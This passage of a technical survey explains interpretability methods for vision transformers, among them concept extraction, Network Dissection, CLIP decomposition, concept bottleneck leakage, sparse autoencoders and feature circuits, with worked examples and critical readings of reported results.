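Attention also makes concepts harder to locate. Because it mixes information between patches, a high coefficient for "wheel" at one token shows where the network stores that information, which may not be where the wheel is. CRAFT avoids part of this problem while learning concepts, because the network processes each crop separately and so can't mix in information from the rest of the image. To locate a concept in a whole photograph, however, CRAFT needs an attribution method that can follow information through attention. Nicolson and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that a transformer's vector for a concept can depend on where the concept appeared in the probe images.

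CRAFT's factorization also assumes that activations are never negative, which is true after a ReLU but not generally in a vision transformer. The residual stream is a sum of vectors whose entries can have either sign, and GELU can output slightly negative numbers. A product of two non-negative matrices can't reproduce negative entries in A. Setting those entries to zero would discard information, since the activations (2, −3) and (2, −1) would become identical.

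The negative numbers are less of a problem if only the coefficients in U have to be non-negative. Each token is then a sum of concepts without subtraction, but the directions in W can point anywhere. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats the existing extraction methods as versions of one problem, learning a dictionary of directions. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), most of these methods differ only in the constraints they place on the two matrices. ACE's clustering fits this description if each segment has a coefficient of 1 for its own cluster and 0 for the others. Sparse autoencoders allow several non-negative coefficients per token but keep most of them at zero, and they can learn one large dictionary for all classes.

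## Describing a vision transformer's parts in words

Someone still has to name the directions a method finds, as well as the network's own neurons and attention heads. Naming them by looking at example images is slow and, as with the woodpecker's "red spot", subjective, so researchers have tried to automate it. Only some of the methods below also test whether a named part affects the prediction.

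### Naming single neurons

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared the neurons of convolutional networks with photographs whose regions carry labels for about 1,200 concepts, from colors to objects. A neuron here is one feature map. They marked the places where a neuron's activation was in its top 0.5%, and measured how well these places matched each concept's labeled regions:

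overlap = area in both / area in either

A neuron gets the name of the best-matching concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04. This is a low bar, since two regions of equal size pass it by sharing 8% of their area. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early network, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of human-written names. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names.

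Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to name single neurons. They applied a random rotation to the last layer's 256 activations, which made each new "neuron" a mixture of the old ones. The network's predictions stay the same if the rotation is undone afterward, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron was 80% lower in the rotated version. At least in AlexNet, the original neurons matched nameable concepts far better than arbitrary directions did.

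Network Dissection can only find concepts that someone has outlined in photographs. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, remove the need for outlines by using CLIP, which gives matching images and texts similar vectors:

1. Compute CLIP's similarity between every photograph in a collection and every word on a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words.
2. Record the neuron's average activation on each photograph.
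3. Choose the word whose similarities best match those activations, giving most weight to the photographs that activate the neuron strongly.

Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the final layer of a scene classifier, where the correct name of each neuron is its class. With the same list of concepts, CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the neurons correctly and Network Dissection named 44%. These are probably the easiest neurons to name, because training ties each one to a word. Oikarinen and Weng also report a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons.

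### CLIP's image vector as a sum

CLIP can also name its own parts, and in this case the names apply to what each part adds to the output. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, start from the residual stream. The final class token is a sum of its starting value z₀ and the outputs of all the layers. CLIP multiplies it by a matrix P to get the image vector, so the image vector is a sum too:

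image vector = P z₀ + Σₗ P · attentionₗ + Σₗ P · feedforwardₗ

Each attention output is in turn a sum over heads h and tokens j. If aⱼ is the class token's attention weight on token j, zⱼ is that token, and W combines the head's value and output matrices, then one head in layer l contributes

c(j, l, h) = aⱼ · P W zⱼ

for each token. Adding these terms over the tokens gives the contribution of one head, and adding them over heads and layers gives the contribution of one patch position. The final normalization would break the sum, so Gandelsman and colleagues treat its scaling factor as a constant for each image.

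Every term has the same length as the image vector and lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so a researcher can score it against any text by taking the dot product of the two vectors. Suppose a text has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and three heads contribute (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Their scores are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 1.1. The sum of the three contributions, (0.5, 1), also scores 1.1. The scores therefore satisfy a kind of completeness, and they can be negative when a term is evidence against the text.

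To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over the ImageNet validation images. Replacing all the feed-forward terms of ViT-L/14, a 24-layer model, lowered its accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing all the attention terms except those of the last four layers also had little effect, so they focused on the 64 heads in those four layers.

### TextSpan and the specialized heads

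TextSpan, their search algorithm, looks for the texts that best describe how a head's contribution varies between images. It starts with 3,498 descriptions written by ChatGPT, such as "An isosceles triangle", and works greedily:

1. Multiply every description's vector by the head's contribution to each image.
2. Keep the description whose products vary most across the images.
3. Remove that direction from the head's contributions and from all the remaining descriptions.
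4. Repeat until the list is long enough.

For example, a head might contribute (3, 1), (−3, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1) to four images. The products of these contributions with "a red object", at (1, 0), have a variance of 5, and those with "a round object", at (0.6, 0.8), have a variance of 2.44. TextSpan picks "a red object" and sets the first component of every contribution and description to zero. "A round object" becomes (0, 0.8), with a variance of 0.64. "A crimson object", a near-synonym of the first choice at (0.98, 0.2), becomes (0, 0.2), with a variance of 0.04, so TextSpan picks "a round object" next.

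Some of the resulting lists have an obvious theme. One head's first five descriptions were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere. Other heads had lists of colors, numbers of objects, letters or places. But many have no theme. One began with dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, that the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, or that several heads may share a role.

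The way the pool of descriptions was built may have made the heads' themes look more consistent than they are. After a first round, ChatGPT was asked for more descriptions of the patterns already found, including colors and letters. If a head's list had a few colors on it, the added descriptions could then fill the rest of the list with colors.

With 60 descriptions per head and averages in place of all other terms, the model still reached 72.8% accuracy. This is weak evidence that the descriptions fit the heads. A head in ViT-L outputs only 64 numbers per token, so its contributions vary in about 64 dimensions, and almost any 60 directions would capture most of that variation. Better evidence is that the descriptions gave higher accuracy than random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60.

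### Removing a background cue and locating objects

If a head handles location, removing it should make CLIP rely less on backgrounds. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto pictures of water or land. CLIP often mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird. They used the TextSpan lists to pick the heads that seemed to describe locations, then replaced these heads' direct contributions with averages. As a control, they removed ten random heads and reported the best of five attempts. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, on whichever combination of bird and background had the lowest accuracy.

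| Model | Intact | Location heads removed | Random heads removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

On ViT-L, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% for landbirds on water and from 66.2% to 77.8% for waterbirds on land. It changed by at most one point for birds on their usual background. We would expect this pattern if the heads had carried information about the background, so the result supports their names. However, a control using a lucky choice of random heads also gained ten points on ViT-L, and the named heads beat that control by only five points on ViT-B.

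Summing the terms by patch position instead gives an attribution map for any text. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, these maps classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 70.3% for Grad-CAM and 65.7% for raw attention. This test measures localization and has the usual limits of such tests. The map also shows where a late layer picked up information, which may have come from elsewhere in the image.

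### Effects that pass through later layers

The sum contains only direct contributions. If an early layer detects fur and a later head uses the result, the sum counts that effect entirely as the later head's contribution. Accuracy drops only slightly without the feed-forward terms, but this doesn't show that CLIP can do without its feed-forward layers, because later layers had already used the feed-forward output.

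Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, follow the signal one step further. A neuron here is one of the hidden numbers in a feed-forward layer. When it is active at token j with strength pⱼ, it adds pⱼ times a fixed vector w to that token, and later heads carry part of this to the class token. The second-order effect adds up these routes over all later heads and tokens:

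second-order effect = Σ (pⱼ · aⱼ) · (P W w)

Only the first factor depends on the image. Each neuron's effect was large for fewer than 2% of images. A single direction approximated that effect well, so the researchers could describe the direction as a weighted sum of text vectors.

The descriptions often combined unrelated things. One neuron's descriptions included both "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effects included both boats and cars. Short names leave out a lot, since it took 128 descriptions per neuron to come close to the model's original accuracy.

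For layer 9 of a ViT-B/32, replacing all the neurons' second-order effects with averages reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations with averages, so that later layers had to recompute everything, reduced it only to 52.3%. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for the loss. The first result measures how much of the final image vector came through these neurons, and the second measures how much the network depends on them when later layers can adjust. The second-order effect is still incomplete, because it ignores how neurons change the queries and keys of later heads, and therefore where those heads attend.

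### Models without a text encoder

DINO, Swin and most supervised vision transformers have no text encoder, so there are no text vectors to compare their parts with. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) automatically splits a model's final vector into parts, then learns one linear map per part so that the mapped parts sum to approximately CLIP's vector for the same image. A penalty keeps each map close to a rotation, so that strong directions in the original part stay strong after mapping.

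The translation could be checked on DeiT, a supervised model, because DeiT's own class vectors can describe each part before translation. On average, only 18.5% of each part's ten class names were the same after translation, and only 8% were when all the parts shared one map. Some of the other names were close to the originals, but a translated name may describe the translation as much as the part.

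Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that many parts encode the same property and that no single part of Swin or MaxViT responds strongly to any property. They therefore rank all the parts for each property instead of giving each part one role. Removing the ten parts most specific to location raised accuracy on the hardest Waterbirds group for all six models, from 73.3% to 81.5% for DeiT and from 80.0% to 91.1% for DINO. Removing random parts had raised accuracy by up to ten points in the CLIP experiment, so gains of this size don't by themselves confirm that the removed parts encode location.

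### Concept bottleneck models

Another approach is to build the names into the network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a network g to predict named concepts from the image and a second network f to predict the class from those concepts alone:

prediction = f(g(x))

A user can read the concept scores and edit one to see how the prediction changes. If a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" in an X-ray is an artifact, she can set the bone spur score to zero and get a corrected prediction.

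Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two networks. Independent training trains f on the true concept labels. Sequential training trains g first, then trains f on g's scores. Joint training optimizes both together, with an adjustable weight on predicting the concepts. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labeled attributes, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of birds, the other two about 24%, and an ordinary network 17.5%. On knee X-rays, all three bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network.

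Predictions of the birds' attributes were about 97% accurate, but the way the birds were labeled makes this figure hard to interpret. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes. A network could therefore score well on "black wings" by recognizing that a bird is a crow, even when its wings are out of view.

Recent designs adapt the idea to vision transformers. In *Leveraging Scale-aware Representations for improved Concept-Representation Alignment in ViTs*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2025) let the patch tokens attend to annotated concepts and, where people have marked a concept's location, penalize attention that falls elsewhere. Good localization is partly a result of this training, so it isn't independent evidence that the model uses the concept.

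### Leakage

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage, where a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't describe. In an extreme example from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a bottleneck with just two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. Since neither concept is ever true, they give no information about whether a digit is odd or even. A second network predicting this from the concept scores should be right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

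The scores are probabilities, so they vary even when the answer is always no. For example, a 9 might score 0.2 on "is 4" because it looks a little like a 4, while a 0 scores 0.01. The second network can use that difference to tell them apart. The networks were trained sequentially, so g was trained without the odd-or-even labels.

Joint training makes leakage worse by rewarding it. In another experiment, the class depended on three concepts, but the bottleneck had only two. A classifier given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two scores must also have carried information about the third concept.

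Rounding each concept score to 0 or 1 reduces leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% on tasks where the concepts were uninformative. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even rounded scores for meaningless random concepts can contain a lot of information about the images. Leakage can also occur with accurate concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

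*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs on two measures of leakage. The first is how much more information a predicted concept gives about the class than the true concept does. The second is how much more information two predicted concepts give about each other than their true values do. Both measures are zero when there is no leakage.

| Design | Concept to class | Between concepts |
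| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM (a vector for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM (a probability distribution for each concept) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM (energy-based) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These figures come from one training run per design. ECBM looks almost perfect only because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, which therefore leak nothing but also explain little. Other designs give the class predictor a second, unnamed vector alongside the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing this vector can greatly reduce accuracy, in which case the named concepts account for only part of the prediction.

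### Names from language models

Language models can now write the descriptions, but the descriptions still need to be checked. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) writes and tests descriptions of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. The method captions the images that most excite or suppress a neuron, condenses the captions into a short description, and generates new pictures from it. A network trained to imitate the neuron then predicts its response to those pictures. For 96.1% of neurons in the visual area V4, the predicted response to pictures meant to excite the neuron was above the 95th percentile of its responses to natural images.

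This is a stricter test than asking people whether a name fits, because the description has to work on new images. A description can still pass while missing part of a neuron's role. For example, "yacht" would pass for the CLIP neuron that also responds to cabriolets.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, reuse names that already exist. They work with models in which a vision transformer passes its patch tokens through a linear map, the projector, to a language model that answers questions about the image. Other researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on the language model's text activations and labeled their features. The new method, VISTA, trains the projector with an extra penalty whenever the text autoencoder can't rebuild an image token e:

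penalty = ‖SAE(e) − e‖²

Image tokens then activate features that already have labels, such as "cat". With DINOv2 and a small Gemma language model, at least one of the three strongest features described something in the image roughly three times as often. A broad label can pass this test easily, so the location results are more informative. When a feature's label matched an object in the photograph, the token that activated the feature most fell inside the object's box 92.7% of the time with DINOv2, 70.2% with I-JEPA (another model trained without labels), and only 20.1% with CLIP.

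Kravets and colleagues also subtracted a feature's direction from the tokens covering an object in 100 photographs, and asked another language model to grade the new description from 0 to 2. The average was 1.43 with DINOv2, compared with 1.06 for the best method that used an autoencoder trained on images, and 0.22 without the penalty. The labeled directions therefore affect the model's answers, but subtracting one can have side effects. When the researchers subtracted the direction for a cat on a couch, the model described a person sitting there instead.

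VISTA's names describe the image tokens after they pass through a projector trained to make them fit the language model. The names show how the language model uses those tokens, but a classifier built directly on the same vision transformer might use quite different information.

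## Sparse autoencoders: learning a dictionary of visual concepts

A neuron here is one entry of a token's vector. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so they have no good one-word name. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) gives the example of a neuron in CLIP that activates for both cellphones and rulers.

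The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2022. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles. But the cosine similarity of two random directions is usually within a few hundredths of zero, so thousands of directions can be almost at right angles. If the network represents each concept with its own direction, the concepts interfere slightly, but this does little harm as long as most of them are absent from any given patch. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, so it responds to many concepts.

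Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that polysemanticity is relative to human vocabulary. A neuron's concepts may seem unrelated only because we have no word for what they share. The cellphone and ruler neuron, for example, might detect a shape common to both objects.

### Training the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concept directions from the activations alone. The common TopK version works as follows:

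1. Run many images through the trained vision transformer and record the token vectors x at one layer.
2. Compute a score for every feature and keep only the k highest, setting the rest to zero: z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)).
3. Rebuild the token from the features that are left: x̂ = W_dec z + b.
4. Adjust W_enc, W_dec and b to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², and repeat over millions of tokens.
5. For each feature, collect the images and patches that activate it most, and look for what they have in common.

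The columns of W_dec form the dictionary. Each column is one feature, and the matching entry of z is that feature's activation. A dictionary usually has many more features than a token has entries. For example, a ViT-B/16 token has 768 entries, so a dictionary 32 times that size has 24,576 features.

The limit on active features is essential because without it, the autoencoder could use 768 features as ordinary coordinates and rebuild every token perfectly without revealing anything about them. Training doesn't use class labels, concept names or the network's predictions, so a feature may describe the images well and still have no effect on the logits.

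### Three directions in two dimensions

Suppose tokens have only two entries, and the network represents three concepts by the directions

wheel = (0.6, 0.8), sky = (0.6, −0.8), fur = (−1, 0)

A patch that shows a wheel at strength 2 has the token (1.2, 1.6), and one that shows sky at strength 2 has (1.2, −1.6). The first neuron is 1.2 in both cases, so it can't tell a wheel from the sky. Now take an autoencoder whose dictionary contains the three directions, with b = 0 and k = 1, and which computes each score by multiplying the token by the direction:

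| Patch | Token | Wheel score | Sky score | Fur score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheel | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | −0.56 | −1.2 |
| Sky | (1.2, −1.6) | −0.56 | 2 | −1.2 |
| Fur | (−2, 0) | −1.2 | −1.2 | 2 |

Keeping the highest score picks the right concept every time, and multiplying its direction by 2 gives back the token exactly.

This works only because each patch contains a single concept. If a patch contained wheel and sky, each at strength 1, and fur at strength 1.2, their contributions would add up to (0, 0). This is also the token for a patch with none of these concepts, so no method could recover them from it.

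### Penalties and budgets

Early sparse autoencoders had no fixed k. They used a ReLU and added a penalty, λ times the sum of the activations, to the squared error. The penalty makes every activation too small. If a single feature of length 1 has the true strength s, the total (s − z)² + λz is lowest at

z = s − λ/2

With s = 2 and λ = 0.4, the autoencoder outputs 1.8, and it misses any feature weaker than 0.2. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, write that the penalty also produces dead features, which never activate.

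TopK avoids the shrinkage but gives a patch of plain sky as many features as a crowded street. BatchTopK shares one budget of active features across a batch, so some inputs can use more than others. Matryoshka autoencoders divide the dictionary into nested groups, each containing the one before it, and train every group to reconstruct the token by itself. This encourages broad concepts in the smallest group and finer ones in the features that larger groups add.

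### Measuring whether a feature has one meaning

Pach and colleagues introduced a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. They scale the feature's activations to between 0 and 1, writing aₙ for image n, and use a separate network to compute the similarity sₙₘ of every pair of images. The score is a weighted average over pairs of different images:

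MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. With that formula, a rarely active feature would score close to zero, but the reported scores go up to 1.00.

They trained autoencoders on the class tokens of CLIP ViT-L/14 for ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 20 active features per image. The results for the Matryoshka version at layer 22 were as follows, where R² is the share of the variation in the tokens that the autoencoder reproduces:

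| Dictionary size | Best score | Average score | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No autoencoder (1,024 neurons) | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| 1,024 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 65.5% |
| 4,096 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 71.5% |
| 16,384 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 75.4% |
| 65,536 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 76.6% |

The paper's main comparison uses the best scores, which are a poor guide to a typical feature. The average is far lower and falls again for the largest dictionary. A score of 1.00 requires images with nearly identical vectors, so the top features may respond to only a few near-duplicate images.

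The neurons' score of 0.01 also exaggerates the difference between neurons and features. A neuron takes positive and negative values, so after scaling, an ordinary image has a weight somewhere in the middle, and nearly every pair of images counts. The neuron's score is then close to the average similarity of two random photographs. A sparse feature is zero for most images, so only the images that activate it count. This would explain why the neurons' scores hardly vary (their standard deviation is 0.0003) and why they all rise to about 0.48 when CLIP ViT-B measures the similarity instead of DINOv2. The features average about 0.6 when CLIP ViT-B is used.

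Human comparisons avoid this problem. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), raters saw the top images and patches for features and neurons without knowing which was which. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features more interpretable than the neurons at every layer. Pach and colleagues also showed people the top images for pairs of units. In 79% of 1,000 pairs, most raters judged the higher-scoring unit to be more focused on one thing.

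Allowing fewer active features per token (a smaller k) makes features more coherent but reconstructs the token less accurately. Jacquier and colleagues trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on a supervised ViT-L/16. Raising k from 32 to 128 increased R² from 0.78 to 0.84 but cut average monosemanticity from 0.35 to 0.16. They partly avoided this trade-off by penalizing the scores that TopK discards. At k = 32, this raised monosemanticity to 0.47 without reducing R².

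### From corners to foreheads

Kim and colleagues also labeled about 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer, from a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2. Features in early layers respond to colors, lines and other local patterns. One in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fits within a single patch. A feature in a middle layer responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animals. Later layers have more features for whole objects.

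Some features match features other researchers had found in convolutional networks. Several second-layer features each respond to curves at one angle, and together they cover all angles. Other early features respond to a particular row, column or patch regardless of what the image shows. Features in the middle layers, such as those for the gap between two objects or for vanishing points, were the hardest to describe, so easily named features are not typical of every layer.

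### Editing one feature

To find out whether a feature affects the output, a researcher can change it and let the network continue. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, rebuild the token with one changed activation and then add back the part of the original that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. If dᵢ is the feature's direction, all the other terms cancel:

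x′ = x + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ) · dᵢ

So the edit moves the token along one direction and changes nothing else in it.

A sparse autoencoder trained on layer 11 of a CLIP ViT-B/16 learned a dictionary of 24,576 features. In a photograph of a blue jay, a feature interpreted as "blue feathers" was active on the wing. Reducing its activation changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In a DINOv2 model with an added layer that labels every patch, suppressing a "sand" feature changed the labels of beach patches to "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels in the rest of the picture stayed nearly the same.

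These examples show that the directions affect the last layer and the classifier, but they are weaker evidence that the features are named correctly. A feature for the blue jay as a species would probably have produced the same change, because the prediction would have switched to the runner-up class. Editing the feature in pictures of other blue birds could show whether it represents the species or the blue coloring. Stevens and colleagues give examples rather than success rates. The next section covers tests that compare the features with random directions.

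Pach and colleagues edited CLIP features inside LLaVA, a language model that receives its image tokens from CLIP. They gave it a blank white image, asked for a love poem and raised a "pencil" feature in every token. As the feature grew stronger, the poem mentioned more of a pencil's attributes, until it was only about pencils. They also tested 1,000 features by asking for a one-word description of the white image. CLIP's similarity between the word and the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259, compared with 0.185 for random pairs of images and class names and 0.283 for correct pairs.

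Large edits can have side effects because the directions overlap. In the two-dimensional example, lowering the wheel feature from 2 to 0 leaves an empty token. Lowering it to −1 gives (−0.6, −0.8), which has a fur score of 0.6 although the patch contained no fur. Pach and colleagues used negative values to remove objects from LLaVA's descriptions. As they lowered a "knife" feature, the model first called the knives wooden utensils and only later left them out.

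### The same dictionary before and after adaptation

A dictionary can also show what changes when someone adapts a network to a new task. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained PatchSAE, a dictionary of 49,152 features, on all the tokens at layer 11 of a CLIP ViT-B/16. They then compared CLIP with a version adapted by MaPLe, which freezes the weights and adds a few trainable tokens. For every class, they listed the features that were active most often before and after the adaptation. The table shows four of their 11 datasets, with the average number of features per class:

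| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Top features in both | New top features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 84.9% | 87.3% | 11.24 | 0.00 |
| Flowers | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 |
| Textures | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.85 | 1.68 |
| Satellite images | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.90 | 4.10 |

Accuracy on flowers rose by more than 30 points with almost no change in the top features. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes instead of creating new ones. Satellite images were the main exception, probably because they look least like CLIP's usual photographs.

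The comparison can find only concepts in the dictionary, which Lim and colleagues trained on the original CLIP. If the adapted network used a new direction, the autoencoder would have to represent it with old features or leave it in the reconstruction error. The result is therefore good evidence that the old features stay active, but weaker evidence that no new ones appear.

The features carry information that the classifier uses. Removing those most typical of a class sharply reduced ImageNet accuracy, while removing the same number of random features made little difference until the number was large. Replacing the tokens with the autoencoder's full reconstruction also reduced accuracy, from 68.3% to 64.8%.

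### A heatmap of a named direction

PatchSAE computes every feature at every patch, so it can show where in a photograph a feature is active. Lim and colleagues multiply each patch by the feature's activation there and get a picture in which, for example, only the yellow flowers are bright. Like an attribution map, this is a heatmap, but it shows a named feature rather than the evidence for a class.

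As with attention maps, the information at a bright patch may have come from elsewhere in the image. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of DINO's concepts, found "Elsewhere" features that are active everywhere except on the object. Classification relies on them, but someone naming one from its heatmap would probably name the background. The study also found features specific to the register tokens. These features capture properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur, so they have no meaningful location.

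A dark patch can also be misleading, because with TopK a feature's activation depends on what else is in the patch. In the example above, a patch with a wheel at strength 1 and sky at strength 1.5 has the token (1.5, −0.4). The wheel score is 0.58 and the sky score is 1.22, so with k = 1 the autoencoder discards the wheel feature, and the wheel heatmap is dark there. Zhang and colleagues call this rank interference.

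They also warn that asking which features detect a concept is different from asking which concepts a feature detects. For example, a feature may activate for every tiger and also for every car. Someone searching for a tiger feature would find it, but would be wrong to label it "tiger". If tigers activate the feature more strongly than cars, someone who looks only at the images with the highest activations could easily make this mistake.

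### Different dictionaries from the same data

Training starts from random weights, and the starting point affects which dictionary comes out. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained the same autoencoder four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. They paired up the features of two dictionaries in the way that made the pairs most similar, and averaged the cosine similarity over all n pairs:

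stability = max over pairings of (1/n) · Σᵢ dᵢ · d′ᵢ

Two training runs that produce identical dictionaries score 1. A TopK autoencoder on DINOv2 scored only about 0.5, despite training on more than 250 million tokens. Fel and colleagues interpret this roughly as half the concepts surviving and half being new. An average of 0.5 could also mean that every direction is 60 degrees away from its partner, which would be worse. In one example, the closest counterpart in the other run to the second most important feature for "rabbit" scored only 0.58.

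Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature for Brazil, which responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another feature responded to crashes in both photographs and cartoons. They found no reliable match for either in DINOv2 and suggest that CLIP learned these concepts from its captions. This is plausible, but DINOv2 may not lack the concepts. They compared only one dictionary per network, and a second run on DINOv2 might have found features that the first missed.

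To make dictionaries more stable between runs, Fel and colleagues require every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that add up to one. If the only activations were (2, 0) and (0, 2), the dictionary could contain (1.5, 0.5) but not (2, −1). A relaxed version allows small departures from this rule. It was about as stable as older methods such as matrix factorization, and it rebuilt the activations as well as standard sparse autoencoders did. The rule itself makes runs more similar, so agreement between them doesn't show that the network uses these directions.

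The concepts may not be single directions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* found pairs of features that point in opposite directions and so act as two ends of one axis. An autoencoder needs two features for such an axis because its activations can't be negative. The paper also proposes a different geometry, based on how attention averages value vectors within each head and sums the results across heads. A token could therefore be a sum of mixtures, such as one of animals that is mostly "rabbit", one of colors that is mostly "brown" and one of textures that is mostly "fluffy".

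In that case, a concept would be a bounded region of activation space. Moving a token toward "rabbit" would strengthen the concept only up to a point, and a large edit could produce activations that no real image produces. The researchers present this as a hypothesis with some empirical support.

### Tracing features from layer to layer

A dictionary for one layer doesn't show how the network arrived at its features. Kim and colleagues trained one for every layer and traced the connections between them. They estimate how much a feature u in one layer affects the output m through a feature d in the next:

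I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u₀)

Here u₀ is the median activation of u over the dataset. If u is 3 above its median, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 2 to the output, then the connection scores 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. The quantity m is the class logit minus the average logit of all classes, so adding the same function to every logit doesn't change m.

One method explains a prediction by tracing a circuit of features back through the model. It picks the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer with the strongest connections to those, and continues back to the first layer. It averages each feature over all the patches, which makes the calculation about 200 times faster but removes the information about location. It also corrects the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers.

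To test a circuit, they set every feature outside it to its median and measured how much of the output remained. The table gives this faithfulness score in percent for 1,500 ImageNet photographs, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Selected neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Selected features, ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
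| Selected features, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

The features clearly beat both the neurons and the random circuits. A second test, which removes the circuit and checks whether the output collapses, is much less informative because removing random features already scored 78% to 90%, compared with over 99% for the selected features.

Kim and colleagues also use the circuits to correct ImageNet classifiers that rely on spurious cues. A person reads the circuit and edits the features that shouldn't count toward the class. Unlike an attribution map, the circuit provides specific features to edit. But the correction depends on the person recognizing the cue from a feature's top images, and the circuit doesn't show which attention heads carried the information.

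### Cross-layer transcoders

Cross-layer transcoders trace a different part of the computation. An autoencoder rebuilds its own input, while a transcoder learns to imitate a step of the network. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained them on the feed-forward networks of CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. At each layer i, the transcoder computes sparse features zᵢ from the tokens that enter the feed-forward network. It then predicts that network's output at layer j from the features of layer j and all earlier layers:

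ŷⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢWᵢⱼ (over i ≤ j)

With 16 times as many features as a token has entries, and up to 128 of them active per token, the transcoders reproduced 85% to 95% of the variation in the outputs, averaged over layers. The middle layers were the hardest to imitate.

Since the prediction is a sum, each earlier layer has a definite contribution cᵢ. Its score is the share of the prediction that points in the same direction:

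scoreᵢ = (cᵢ · ŷⱼ) / ‖ŷⱼ‖²

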